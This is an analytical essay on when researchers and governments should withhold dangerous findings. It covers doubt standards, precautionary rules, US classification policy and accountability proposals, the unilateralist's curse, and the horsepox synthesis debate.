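Opportunistic attackers complicate this because they have almost no other way to get the model and gain nearly its full value from release. Commey assumed the waiting times rather than measuring them, and each of the four release policies in Commey's analysis comes out best for some values. The analysis is most useful for showing that a single figure for all attackers can hide the group that matters most.

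#### What attackers already have and can use

Shevlane and Dafoe offer the fullest checklist for estimating added harm. They begin with what attackers would know without the publication and warn against looking only at the most capable attackers. A state may be able to reproduce a finding without help, but there are usually many more people who can't.

A similar test appeared in a 1982 National Academy of Sciences report on scientific secrecy. Its criteria for restricting unclassified research included a belief that adversaries did not already have the findings, according to *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* (Imperiale and Relman, 2017).

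Approaches differ on cases where attackers would get the result anyway because another laboratory is about to publish it. Under Douglas's approach, the other laboratory's publication counts like any other way the harm could happen. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude it, because they judge publication as a policy for the whole field. On their view, if the 90% in the table came entirely from expected publications by other laboratories, expected harm would still be 50 and the team should withhold.

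Hagendorff makes two further points against the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. The team ought to estimate how likely that is, and scientists who hold back may encourage others to do the same. These arguments are good when a field can still coordinate, but weaker once it can't. After Joliot's group published in 1939, for example, continued silence at Columbia would have kept very little from German physicists.

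The next step is to ask whether attackers could use the result. They would have to come across it, understand it, and get enough of what they need from it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extremes. Some discoveries are so difficult that only a handful of scientists could make them, so publication helps even very capable attackers. Some software attacks come as finished code that a person with almost no skill can run. The parts of a single AI paper can differ in the same way. The central idea may help experts most, while the trained model may help people who couldn't afford to train one.

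Defensive research can also help attackers. The design of a detector, for instance, may show them how to avoid detection.

#### Whether defenders can respond

How much publication helps defenders depends largely on whether a good, cheap fix exists. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on the problem after publication. Some weaknesses have no cheap fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and people would have had to change the locks building by building. Nuclear knowledge is a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

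Biology may now be closer to these cases than to software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may widen that advantage. It also warns that well-meant defensive research could make the risks worse.

Software flaws are the usual example of disclosure that helps defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Many people in the 2019 debate over GPT-2 borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of the model to show that partial publication was futile. One of them criticised OpenAI's delay of several months, noting that security researchers often wait only about a month.

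Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison misleads because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no update can remove. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it could require surveillance of calls and would flag some genuine speakers.

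Attackers can also use detectors to select output that evades them. Grover's developers found that when they filtered the model's fake news articles through their detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Their argument is weaker when the AI result is itself a software flaw that someone can patch.

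A team can work through all of this and still not have a numerical estimate of the risk. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how much risk AI models that anyone can download add to the risk from models that companies keep on their own servers. Many companies have released downloadable models, so researchers have far more evidence about them than they would have about a new and unfamiliar result.

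### Improbable catastrophes

The main objection to a doubt standard is that it favours publication when harm is improbable but catastrophic. A team using the 0.7 test would publish the severe result in the table even if *H* were a million instead of a thousand. Catastrophic misuse is rare, so there is little evidence about it and experts disagree. If their disagreement counts as significant doubt, the case for publishing is stronger when less is known about a catastrophic risk.

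Experts can disagree enormously about risk. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reviews a dispute over experiments that make viruses more transmissible or more deadly. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic, which might kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, who had run one of the most controversial experiments, took his own safety precautions into account and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. That is about three million times less likely than even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. These estimates concern laboratory accidents, for which there are at least some records, whereas there is even less evidence for estimating the risk of deliberate misuse.

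#### The precautionary position

A precautionary rule reverses the doubt standard, so doubt about safety counts against publication. The German Ethics Council took this position on research with serious potential for misuse. As *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* explains, the rule puts the burden on scientists to show that such research should go ahead and that they are doing it responsibly.

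The idea has weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak one: governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to publication, this form would stop a team from dismissing a danger merely because nobody had proved it, but it would not necessarily require the team to withhold anything.

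The strongest form forbids any action that might cause serious harm. According to Selgelid, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this gives no guidance, because doing nothing might cause serious harm too. Under this rule, for example, the Microsoft team could neither have published the gap in DNA screening nor kept quiet about it.

Another cautious approach, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Selgelid gives an invented example about flu research. Without the research, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million. With it, better control measures bring the expected toll down to 9.66 million, but there is a 0.06% chance that an engineered virus kills 2.5 billion. The cost-benefit rule favours doing the research, and maximin favours refusing it.

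The cost-benefit rule may not give the better answer here. Selgelid compares the choice to betting on one roll of a die, where a player loses $100,000 on a six and wins $20,001 on any other number. The bet is worth 83 cents on average, but hardly anyone who isn't rich would take it. A cautious team might likewise withhold the result in the third row of the table, where publication has the better average outcome but still carries a 0.5% chance of an added harm of 1,000.

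Maximin goes too far in the other direction because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is and how much good a team gives up to avoid it. Sunstein's own proposal applies only to catastrophes whose probability passes some minimum. The philosopher Steve Clarke objects that even this narrower rule can give conflicting instructions when both options carry a catastrophic risk above the minimum. He also asks what precaution adds to a cost-benefit analysis that already includes serious risks.

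#### Doubt about the need to withhold

A defender of the doubt standard can reply that the order refers to doubt about the need to classify, not doubt about whether harm will occur. In the severe case, a team that trusts its figures has no doubt about the need to withhold, because it expects harm of 50 and a benefit of 10, even though the chance of harm is only 5%. On this reading, the confidence test misapplies the doubt standard.

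This reply answers the objection when the odds of a catastrophe are long but known. They are rarely known, and the objection still holds when they aren't. Suppose the team thinks *p* could be 0.1% or 5% and has no idea which. The break-even point is 1%, so the team should publish if the lower figure is right and withhold if the higher one is. Under the doubt standard, it would publish, because it has plenty of doubt about the need to withhold. Under the cost-benefit rule, it would average the two figures to get 2.55% and withhold, because expected harm is then 25.5.

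#### A threshold that falls as harm rises

Another reply is to require less certainty when the possible harm is greater. The US order instead uses the same standard, "reasonably could be expected", at all three levels of classification, so more serious damage raises the level without lowering the likelihood required.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the more severe and irreversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence for a claim of safety should be. Aviation regulators follow this principle and aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose a similar number for AI, because the field has no comparable accident records.

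In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to AI models that anyone can download. A company can monitor a model on its own servers and withdraw it, but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. They conclude that developers should set more conservative triggers for extra precautions before such a release.

If the threshold always equaled *B*/*H*, the doubt standard would become the cost-benefit rule. A team that still wanted to favor publication could add a margin, withholding only when expected harm is at least twice the benefit lost. It would then withhold the severe result (50 against 20), unless attackers would probably get it anyway (5 against 20), and publish the mild one (3.75 against 8). The margin could be larger when a government imposes the restriction. Selgelid argues that censoring a study requires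 stronger grounds than declining to fund it, because censorship interferes directly with free speech and academic freedom.

A sliding threshold can fall almost to zero. If *H* is a million and *B* is 10, a team with the twofold margin would withhold at any probability above 0.002%. Nobody can estimate the chance of misuse that finely, so anyone who imagines a large enough disaster could justify withholding almost anything. The standard must still require some minimum of evidence, such as a credible account of who would use the result and how. The order's requirement that officials identify or describe the damage partly serves this purpose.

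#### A short delay while someone resolves the doubt

The order itself provides for temporary secrecy when it is unclear whether information should be classified. A government employee or contractor without classification authority who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which must decide within 30 days.

Imperiale and Relman, both microbiologists, argue more broadly for delay. They accept that nobody can control information completely, but argue that barriers will discourage some attackers and slow others. They also reject the argument that publication must be safe because nobody has yet misused the dangerous papers already in print. They point out that in 2000 someone could have said the same about flying airliners into large buildings. A single misuse would probably also lead to hasty, badly designed controls on research,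 so *H* should include the openness scientists would then lose.

A delay is valuable when it gives someone time to find out more. Suppose the 5% chance of harm in the severe case is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a 10% chance and no chance, and that three months of study would show which is true but reduce the benefit of publishing by 0.5. The team would then withhold the result if the danger is real and otherwise publish it, gaining 9.5. The delay is therefore worth 4.75 on average, compared with zero for withholding the result permanently and a loss of 40 for publishing at once.

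Delay can also give defenders a head start, but only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With a six-month delay and Commey's assumed waiting time for attackers, defenders who need three months on average have about a 74% chance of meeting both deadlines. If they need a year on average, the chance falls to about 32%.

The case for waiting weakens with time. On the same assumptions, the chance that an attacker already has a substitute reaches 80% after about 20 months. At that point, publishing becomes the better choice in the severe case if defenders still need the result. A team that is right to withhold a result now could therefore be wrong to keep withholding it in two years.

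A delay helps only if someone studies the risk while it lasts. Routine renewals keep patent secrecy orders in force, and a laboratory could avoid this by extending a delay only when the team has learned something that strengthens the case for withholding. But if the three months pass and the team still can't tell whether the risk is 10% or nothing, the expected harm is still 50 and the decision is no easier. A laboratory that publishes just because its deadline has arrived makes the same mistake as one using the confidence test.

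## Making individuals responsible for withholding

Under a doubt standard, someone has to decide whether the doubt about a result is significant. That person may take more care if others can find out who decided and ask why. Obama's 2009 order on classified information makes individuals responsible for their decisions in six ways, mostly to make officials more reluctant to classify information.

Only the U.S. president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority may classify information for the first time. Each delegation of this authority identifies an official by name or position, and agency heads must keep delegations to the minimum. These limits are meant to stop just any employee from imposing secrecy out of habit. About 2,300 officials held the authority in 2012 and 2013, according to *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related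 to National Security* (Lin, 2014).

These officials make only a small share of classification decisions. Most are derivative, meaning an employee marks a new document secret because it repeats secret information or falls under a classification guide. Lin estimates that there are hundreds of times as many derivative decisions as original ones.

Anyone who classifies a document, including a derivative classifier, must put their name and position or a personal identifier on it. They then can't easily disown the decision, and a reader with doubts knows whom to ask. An official who makes an original classification decision must also give a concise reason, a requirement meant to make them check the rules first.

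Those officials need training every calendar year in how to avoid overclassification, among other topics. Overclassification means making information secret when the rules don't justify it. Anyone who misses the training loses the authority until they take it, unless the agency grants a waiver. The aim is to correct the impression that the job is only to protect secrets.

The order also says that people with access to classified information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its classification if they think it shouldn't be secret, and it bars agencies from retaliating. Under *Title 32* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which has the detailed rules for applying the order, a challenger need only ask in writing why something is classified. The agency has 60 days to answer or give a date for its answer, and after 120 days without a response the challenger can go to the interagency appeals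 panel. These protections are meant to get readers to speak up when they would otherwise defer to a colleague.

Officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently classify something in violation of the order face the same range of penalties as those who leak secrets, from a reprimand to dismissal. Agencies must promptly remove the classification authority of anyone who shows a pattern of error. The penalties are meant to deter needless secrecy as well as leaks, but agencies almost never impose them for overclassification.

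### Reasons that nobody has to write down

An official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause, but the Code of Federal Regulations does not require a written description at the time of the decision. The official must justify the decision in writing only if someone later challenges it or demands access.

The concise reason on the document doesn't fill this gap, because officials can simply cite one of the order's eight categories. The marking "1.4(b)", for example, means that a document concerns foreign government information, but it doesn't explain what harm disclosure would cause. President Clinton introduced the requirement to give a reason in 1995. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011) recounts that two years later, a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan found that citing a category did little to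 stop officials from classifying by rote.

Most decisions therefore never get a written explanation. Goitein and Shapiro counted 722 formal challenges and nearly 77 million classification decisions in fiscal 2010. Challengers may also have to complain to the person who made the decision. In one year's inspections, 18% of documents had no line showing who had classified them or what source the classification came from.

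A laboratory would have the same gap if a manager could withhold a dataset by writing "biosecurity" next to it. A useful reason would describe who might misuse the data, what it would let them do that they can't do already, and what evidence would change the manager's mind. The manager should write the reason down when making the decision, because people defending a decision two years later tend to look for reasons that support it.

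### The Brennan Center's proposal

In a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, Goitein and Shapiro argued that officials broke the existing rules because almost every incentive favoured secrecy, so better rules alone would change little. They proposed a trial at one or two agencies, with the Information Security Oversight Office evaluating it over two to three years.

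The plan begins with a short electronic form. An official making an original classification decision would describe the damage disclosure could cause and explain why it justified the chosen level of secrecy and why the information belonged in its category. The official would also certify having no significant doubt about the need to classify. In urgent cases, an official could classify first and complete the form within ten days, but the classification would lapse if the official missed the deadline. Derivative classifiers working from a guide would cite the exact paragraph and explain why it applied.

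Each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence from management, would then audit a random sample of perhaps 20 to 30 documents per person. Agencies would audit every official with original authority each year where possible, and a random selection of derivative classifiers. Poor results would lead to a second audit six months later if the auditor found any of three things:

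- The classifier had ignored procedural requirements.
- More than 25% of the decisions were wrong or unsupported.
- The classifier had made even one document secret for a forbidden purpose, such as hiding misconduct.

The 25% limit leaves room for honest disagreement. If an auditor checks 20 documents and recognises every error, an official who gets 10% of decisions wrong would exceed the limit only about 1% of the time, compared with about 87% for an official who gets 40% wrong. A small sample is enough to tell a careful official from a careless one, provided the auditor can recognise the errors. Goitein and Shapiro concede that inspectors might lack the expertise to see through a plausible justification, and suggest that they consult the interagency panel on difficult cases.

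The consequences would escalate with each further failure: remedial training, a negative report in the personnel file, temporary suspension of the authority to classify, and finally permanent loss of that authority. Managers whose staff kept failing could lose bonuses. An agency that improperly classified more than a quarter of its sampled documents would appear in the annual report to the president, and would have to produce a plan if the rate didn't fall.

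The plan would also protect people who decide against secrecy. Agencies could not punish a derivative classifier for leaving something unclassified unless a marked document, a current guide or an explicit oral instruction clearly required classification. Officials with original authority would have similar protection for reasonable decisions made in good faith. Goitein and Shapiro feared that without these protections, classifiers would face punishment whichever way they erred.

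Finally, people could challenge secrecy anonymously and collect about $50 for a successful challenge within the agency, or $100 for a successful appeal to the panel. The original classifier would face punishment only for a willful or egregious violation, which matters because employees may be reluctant to get a colleague into trouble.

#### Would written reasons change anything?

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) supported a trial but doubted the premise. FAS's *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a commentary that shares the report's title, argues that few officials knowingly classify things they shouldn't, and that almost any official can come up with a rationale if the form asks for one. The commentary recommends that a wide range of people review decisions, so that no single person's or agency's bias towards secrecy determines the outcome.

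Goitein and Shapiro had anticipated boilerplate answers, and argued that an official who used them carelessly would risk a bad audit. They also expected a form to deter people who classify only because it is easy. Both sides could be right about different officials. A form will probably do more to stop an official who has no reason to classify than one who sincerely believes a poor reason. The second official needs a reviewer who knows the subject and doesn't share that official's assumptions.

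Lin thought Goitein and Shapiro had overlooked a simpler cause, that classifying costs the classifier's office nothing. He proposed charging offices for each classified word, and more for higher levels of secrecy. At an illustrative 5 units for each Secret word and 50 for each Top Secret word, a document with 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words would cost 12,250 units. Offices would have a budget for this and could keep what they didn't spend. No one would need to prove that a particular decision was wrong, but an office would pay as much to classify a harmless paragraph as a dangerous one of equal length, so an office short of money might release something it ought to protect.

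#### Whether anyone tried it

Parts of the idea have older precedents. In 2006, the Army introduced a standard method to help officials judge how much damage disclosure would do (Aftergood 2006). Its *Standardized Methodology for Making Classification Decisions* recommended the method as a "best business practice", along with an online tutorial. Congress also told inspectors general in the Reducing Over-Classification Act to assess how well their agencies followed classification rules. But the Act did not require them to review individual officials' decisions, the part of the Brennan plan that would make someone answerable.

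In 2014 Lin still described the plan as a proposal. In August 2026 the federal rules still did not require its first step, which is for officials to describe the damage in writing when they classify something. An individual agency could have tried parts of the plan without a change in those rules. The plan sets out in detail how to make officials answer for needless secrecy, but there is no good evidence of how well it works.

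### When accountability makes people defensive

Officials who classify documents have always faced some accountability, but it can encourage them to withhold too much. A Defense Department committee quoted by Goitein and Shapiro found in 1956 that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely for over-protecting it. The committee concluded that subordinates understandably tended to "play safe".

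Attaching an official's name to each decision could make this worse. If the only people who see the name are superiors worried about leaks, the official has one more reason to classify. The effect of accountability depends on who asks for an explanation and which mistakes they look for.

Blame can distort a reviewer's decision. Suppose a reviewer expects 100 units of blame for releasing a result that someone misuses, and 1 unit for withholding a result that would have been harmless. A reviewer who wants only to avoid blame will withhold whenever the chance of misuse exceeds about 1%. If audits raise the blame for needless withholding to 20 units, the threshold rises to about 17%. Protecting reviewers who release results in good faith raises it further by reducing the blame they expect for misuse.

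A 1% threshold for withholding may be right for a result that could kill a million people. But a reviewer who fears blame will use much the same threshold for a result that could do only minor damage, because they set it according to the blame they might face rather than the harm and benefit to everyone else.

One remedy is to judge reviewers on how they reached a decision, not on what happened afterwards. Judging by outcomes can penalize a sound decision to publish that turns out badly, and it favors reviewers who withhold everything. The audits in the Brennan plan mostly avoid this problem because they examine the reason the official gave and whether it fits the document. A laboratory could do the same by having someone outside the project review a random sample of its releases and refusals each year.

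### The unilateralist's curse

When any of several teams can publish a result, the team with the most favourable estimate of the value of publishing decides for all of them, so even careful, unbiased teams can publish too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, in which the winning bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

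Suppose five teams have each found the same dangerous result, and publishing it has a true value of −1, meaning it would do more harm than good. The teams don't know this value, so each makes its own estimate, with a random, normally distributed error (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A team publishes if its estimate is above zero, so it wrongly publishes when its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 16%.

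If each of *N* teams independently publishes with probability *p*, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If five well-meaning teams each correctly withhold a harmful result 84% of the time, there is a 58% chance that at least one will publish it.

The table compares ways of making the decision. The last column covers a result that is worth publishing, with a true value of +1.

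| Rule for five teams | Chance of publication, true value −1 | Chance of publication, true value +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any team may publish | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One team decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any team may veto | 0.01% | 42% |
| Any team may publish, and each withholds only if its estimate is below −1 | 97% | Over 99.9% |
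| Majority vote, and each team votes to withhold only if its estimate is below −1 | 50% | Over 99.9% |

The last two rows show the results when each team also applies a doubt standard. If a team had no other information and its estimate were exactly −1, it would be about 84% sure that publication was harmful, so withholding only below that point is like requiring high confidence. Each team then publishes the harmful result half the time, and at least one of five does so 97% of the time. A doubt standard that might usefully correct one overcautious official can therefore be disastrous when several independent teams follow it. Even if the teams decide by majority vote, the harmful result is still published 50% of the time.

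The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one party can block publication. Under such a veto rule, the result worth publishing is published only 42% of the time, because the most pessimistic team decides. American declassification has this weakness when one agency has to refer records to another.

These figures assume that the teams' errors are independent. Scientists in the same field read the same papers and often share the same blind spots, which weakens the effect. If all five teams made the same error, they would behave like a single team and the probability would fall to 16%. Pooling their estimates would not help, because the average would contain that same error.

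#### How much the curse matters in practice

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the historical objection that much progress came from people who acted against the opinion of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites the historical record as evidence that acting alone usually does good.

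Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that the curse may have done good in periods when other pressures, such as deference to the Church, made people too reluctant to act alone. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so the pressure against acting alone may be weak or absent. On this argument, the curse could have been useful among government officials who were too afraid to release anything, and harmful among scientists competing to publish.

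Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for testing, because the later stages are designed to catch such dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and improbable disasters, where society has little experience and no later check. Publishing a dangerous method often fits this description.

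### The horsepox paper

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. According to *Synthetic viruses* (Thiel, 2018), nobody had reported a horsepox infection since the 1980s, and the virus may have been extinct. The team hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine with milder side effects. But horsepox is closely related to the smallpox virus, so the same general approach could help someone recreate smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before a global campaign eradicated it.

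Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, acknowledge this danger and defend the paper. They argue that skilled scientists could already find the relevant knowledge in earlier publications, and that the work still requires advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. They also think governments should control the pathogens rather than try to hold back the technology. They had told the World Health Organization (WHO) of their research interests, obtained their university's approval and commissioned a legal review. Four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request.

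Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, answers that the paper lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox. He considers it unwise to put the complete instructions in one place, even if the advance was small. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* likewise describes the method as one that many molecular biologists could use to make a group of viruses previously thought too difficult to synthesise. The dispute is partly about which potential attackers matter. The most expert could perhaps have managed without the paper, but it may have helped people slightly less skilled than its authors.

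The benefits were also in dispute. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, finds the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. Inglesby adds that the team could have studied the vaccine without publishing the method, and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared its own horsepox strain. But the paper did lead the US government and DNA companies to consider how to strengthen their screening of orders. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, says the affair showed the need for better screening, but notes that press coverage spelled out the paper's implications and spread the hazard further.

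#### Who answered for publishing it

Evans's team consulted more people than most scientists do, but the reviewers covered different questions. The university's biosafety officers checked whether the work met safety standards, and the lawyers checked whether it was legal. Evans thought the authorities might not have fully appreciated the work's significance. He sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but according to Inglesby the team didn't ask for that committee's approval or tell it about the work until the virus existed.

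Several scientists and public health experts then wrote to the publisher to oppose publication. The publisher replied that its internal committee had reviewed the paper and that publication would go ahead. It has not published the committee's deliberations, so outsiders can't tell who concluded that the benefits of releasing the method justified the global risk, or how they reached that conclusion.

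Making someone answer only for withholding has a weakness under a disclosure default, because no one has to sign a decision to publish, even after informed people have objected. A laboratory could keep the default for ordinary results and require a named person to give written reasons for releasing a result over a serious objection.

The curse also applies to journals. Inglesby notes that several may reject a paper, but its authors need only one to accept it. If five journals each had an independent 16% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, authors who tried them in turn would get it published 58% of the time.

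Experts still disagree about whether publication did more harm than good, so the case doesn't prove that the curse caused a mistake. *Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018), published in *PLOS Pathogens*, introduced four differing opinions on the paper. But only people who favoured publication could act on their view, since opponents could do no more than write letters.

### Sharing the decision

Teams can avoid the curse by pooling what they know. In the table, averaging the five estimates gives the best results overall, with a 1% chance of publishing the harmful result and a 99% chance of publishing the good one. People outside the team may also know a safer way to reach the same goal. If the horsepox researchers had consulted more widely at the start, they might have learned that they could get an existing strain. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) also recommends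 anticipating hazards before the work begins.

Some evidence suggests that outside reviewers often disagree with an agency's decision to withhold information. Lin cites Aftergood's finding that the interagency appeals panel released at least some of the information agencies had withheld in a clear majority of the disputes it reviewed. This doesn't show that most secrets are unnecessary, because people presumably appeal the decisions they think are weakest.

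Sharing dangerous information has limits because each additional reviewer could leak it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that teams may also be unaware of one another, and that people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

#### Voting and deferring to the group

A majority vote settles the matter without requiring agreement, and one extreme estimate can't decide the outcome. Deciding who should vote is harder. If only teams able to publish the result can vote, voters may lean towards publication, because scientists who thought the research too dangerous never did it. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the decision would affect, or everyone competent to judge it. They also ask whether a group should give a vote to a member who intends to ignore any vote that goes against them.

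Teams that can't communicate could each imagine how such a vote would go and publish only if they expect a majority to agree. They could also raise their own threshold for publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold by assuming that the values of results are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the same spread as the errors in the teams' estimates. For four teams, the best rule is to publish only if the estimate exceeds 1. If the true value is −1, this rule reduces the chance that at least one team publishes from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the chance is still 94%, because only one of the four estimates has to exceed the threshold.

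Deferring to one decision-maker also works, however the group picks that person. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of letting the tallest person decide. In the table, this gives a 16% chance of publishing the harmful result, which is far better than 58% but worse than a vote, because nobody corrects the tallest person's mistakes. A laboratory that makes one named manager responsible for releases uses a version of this rule. The rule prevents the curse inside the laboratory only if nobody else there can publish, and it doesn't stop rival laboratories from publishing.

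Groups can defer to an existing institution instead. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference the following February could agree on guidelines. This worked because nearly everyone able to do the experiments accepted the pause. Deferring to national law is less effective when teams in several countries have found the same result, because the law of the most permissive country then determines whether it is published.

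#### A right to delay without a veto

A right to delay would let any one reviewer pause publication for a fixed period, after which the group decides by majority vote. In the five-team example, at least one team would object to the harmful result more than 99.9% of the time, so the group would almost always review it again. At least one team would also object to the good result 58% of the time. A veto would keep the good result unpublished in those cases, while a right to delay would only postpone it.

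The rule has to allow one delay per result, rather than one per reviewer. Otherwise, five reviewers could each impose a three-month delay in turn and hold a paper back for 15 months without winning a vote. The person asking for the delay should also have to state a concern that someone can investigate before the delay ends.

What happens when the period ends also matters. If the result stays secret until the group votes, anyone who wants secrecy has little reason to hurry. A US document, for example, stays classified while a challenge to its classification is pending.

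A laboratory can let most results be published if nobody calls the vote in time. If releasing a result could contribute to a catastrophe, it would be safer to require the vote before publication and make a named person responsible for holding the vote on schedule. Even this arrangement binds only people who have accepted it. In 1939, Szilard's colleagues at Columbia could delay their own papers but had no way to delay Joliot's.

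## Why US officials classify too much despite the rule

President Jimmy Carter told officials in 1978 not to classify information when they were in doubt. His successor reversed the rule, and later presidents restored it, deleted it and restored it again. Officials and commissions complained of overclassification throughout. Comparing the periods with and without the rule reveals little about its effect, because so much else changed in those years. There is better evidence on why individual officials choose secrecy.

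### Five presidents and one rule

President Carter said the government "classifies too much information, classifies it too highly and for too long", according to Time's *Carter sets new rules on secrets*. His *Executive Order 12065*, signed on 28 June 1978, required officials with "reasonable doubt" about whether to classify something to leave it unclassified, and those with reasonable doubt about the level to choose the less restrictive one. Officials could classify information only if they expected its disclosure to cause "identifiable damage", and secrecy normally ended after six years.

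President Reagan replaced the previous order on 2 April 1982 with *National Security Information* (1982). When officials doubted whether information should be classified, they now had to protect it as if it were until someone with classification authority decided, within 30 days. If they doubted which level applied, they had to use the higher one in the meantime. Reagan also dropped the word "identifiable" and the six-year limit.

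News reports called the new rule a presumption of secrecy. Schroeder (1982), a Justice Department lawyer, disagreed in *An Overview of Executive Order 12356*, arguing that nobody can undo a mistaken disclosure, whereas the rule would only briefly delay the release of harmless information. The head of the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors classification across the government, summed up the rule as "when in doubt, find out".

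*Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (Kosar, 2009) nonetheless describes Reagan's order as telling officials to err on the side of classification. Schroeder was right that the protection was temporary. But the order had no instruction for cases where doubt remained after 30 days, and it required officials to classify information that met the criteria.

President Clinton brought back Carter's approach on 17 April 1995, over strong opposition from intelligence and defence officials. *Executive Order 12958* (1995), in the Federal Register, bars officials from classifying information if there is "significant doubt" about the need to do so, and that wording is still in force. "Significant" suggests more doubt than "reasonable" does, so the rule may have applied to fewer cases than Carter's.

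President George W. Bush deleted both of Clinton's doubt rules on 25 March 2003. The opening of the amended text, *Executive Order 12958* (2003), mentions defence against transnational terrorism, but according to Kosar, the review that led to it began in the summer of 2001, before the September 11 attacks. President Obama restored Clinton's wording in an order of 29 December 2009, most of which took effect in late June 2010.

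### What the yearly counts can show

If the rule had a strong effect, officials should have classified less while it was in force. The table uses the oversight office's yearly counts, which separate original classification decisions from derivative decisions, which apply the original ones. US fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Instruction for doubtful cases | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
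|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Protect for up to 30 days, then decide | 2,030,770 | 9.8 million |
| 1997 | Do not classify | 158,788 | 6.4 million |
| 2001 | Do not classify | 260,678 | 32.8 million |
| 2004 | None | 351,150 | 15.3 million |
| 2010 | None until late June, then do not classify | 224,734 | 76.6 million |
| 2016 | Do not classify | 39,240 | 55.2 million |
| 2017 | Do not classify | 58,501 | 49 million |

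The number of original classification decisions only partly supports the view that the rule worked. It was far lower under Clinton's rule than under Reagan's, higher after Bush deleted Clinton's rule, and lower again after Obama restored it. But more than half of the rise between 1997 and 2004 had happened by the end of fiscal 2001, when Clinton's rule was still in force. Derivative decisions fell by more than half between 2001 and 2004, even though Bush deleted the rule during that period.

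The counts also vary widely under the same rule. Under Reagan's order, original decisions rose 66% in a single year, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1987 Report to the President*. That increase of about 800,000 decisions is more than twice the total for any later year in the table. Under Obama's order, original decisions rose 14% in 2015, according to the National Archives' *2016 Press Releases*, then fell 27% in 2016 and rose 49% in 2017.

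War and diplomacy explain some of this. In Schroeder's article, the head of the oversight office calls world affairs the most important influence on the number of classification decisions. Under Carter's order, classification rose by about 10% between fiscal 1979 and 1980, largely because of the hostage crisis in Iran. The Cold War continued in 1987 but had ended by 1997, and in 2004 the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq.

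The number of officials allowed to make original classification decisions also fell, from 6,721 in 1987 to 2,215 in 2016. This may have reduced the number of decisions, but it can't explain the rise after 1997, when the number of officials barely changed. The Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1997 Report to the President* lists 4,010 such officials, and its *Report to the President 2004* lists 4,007.

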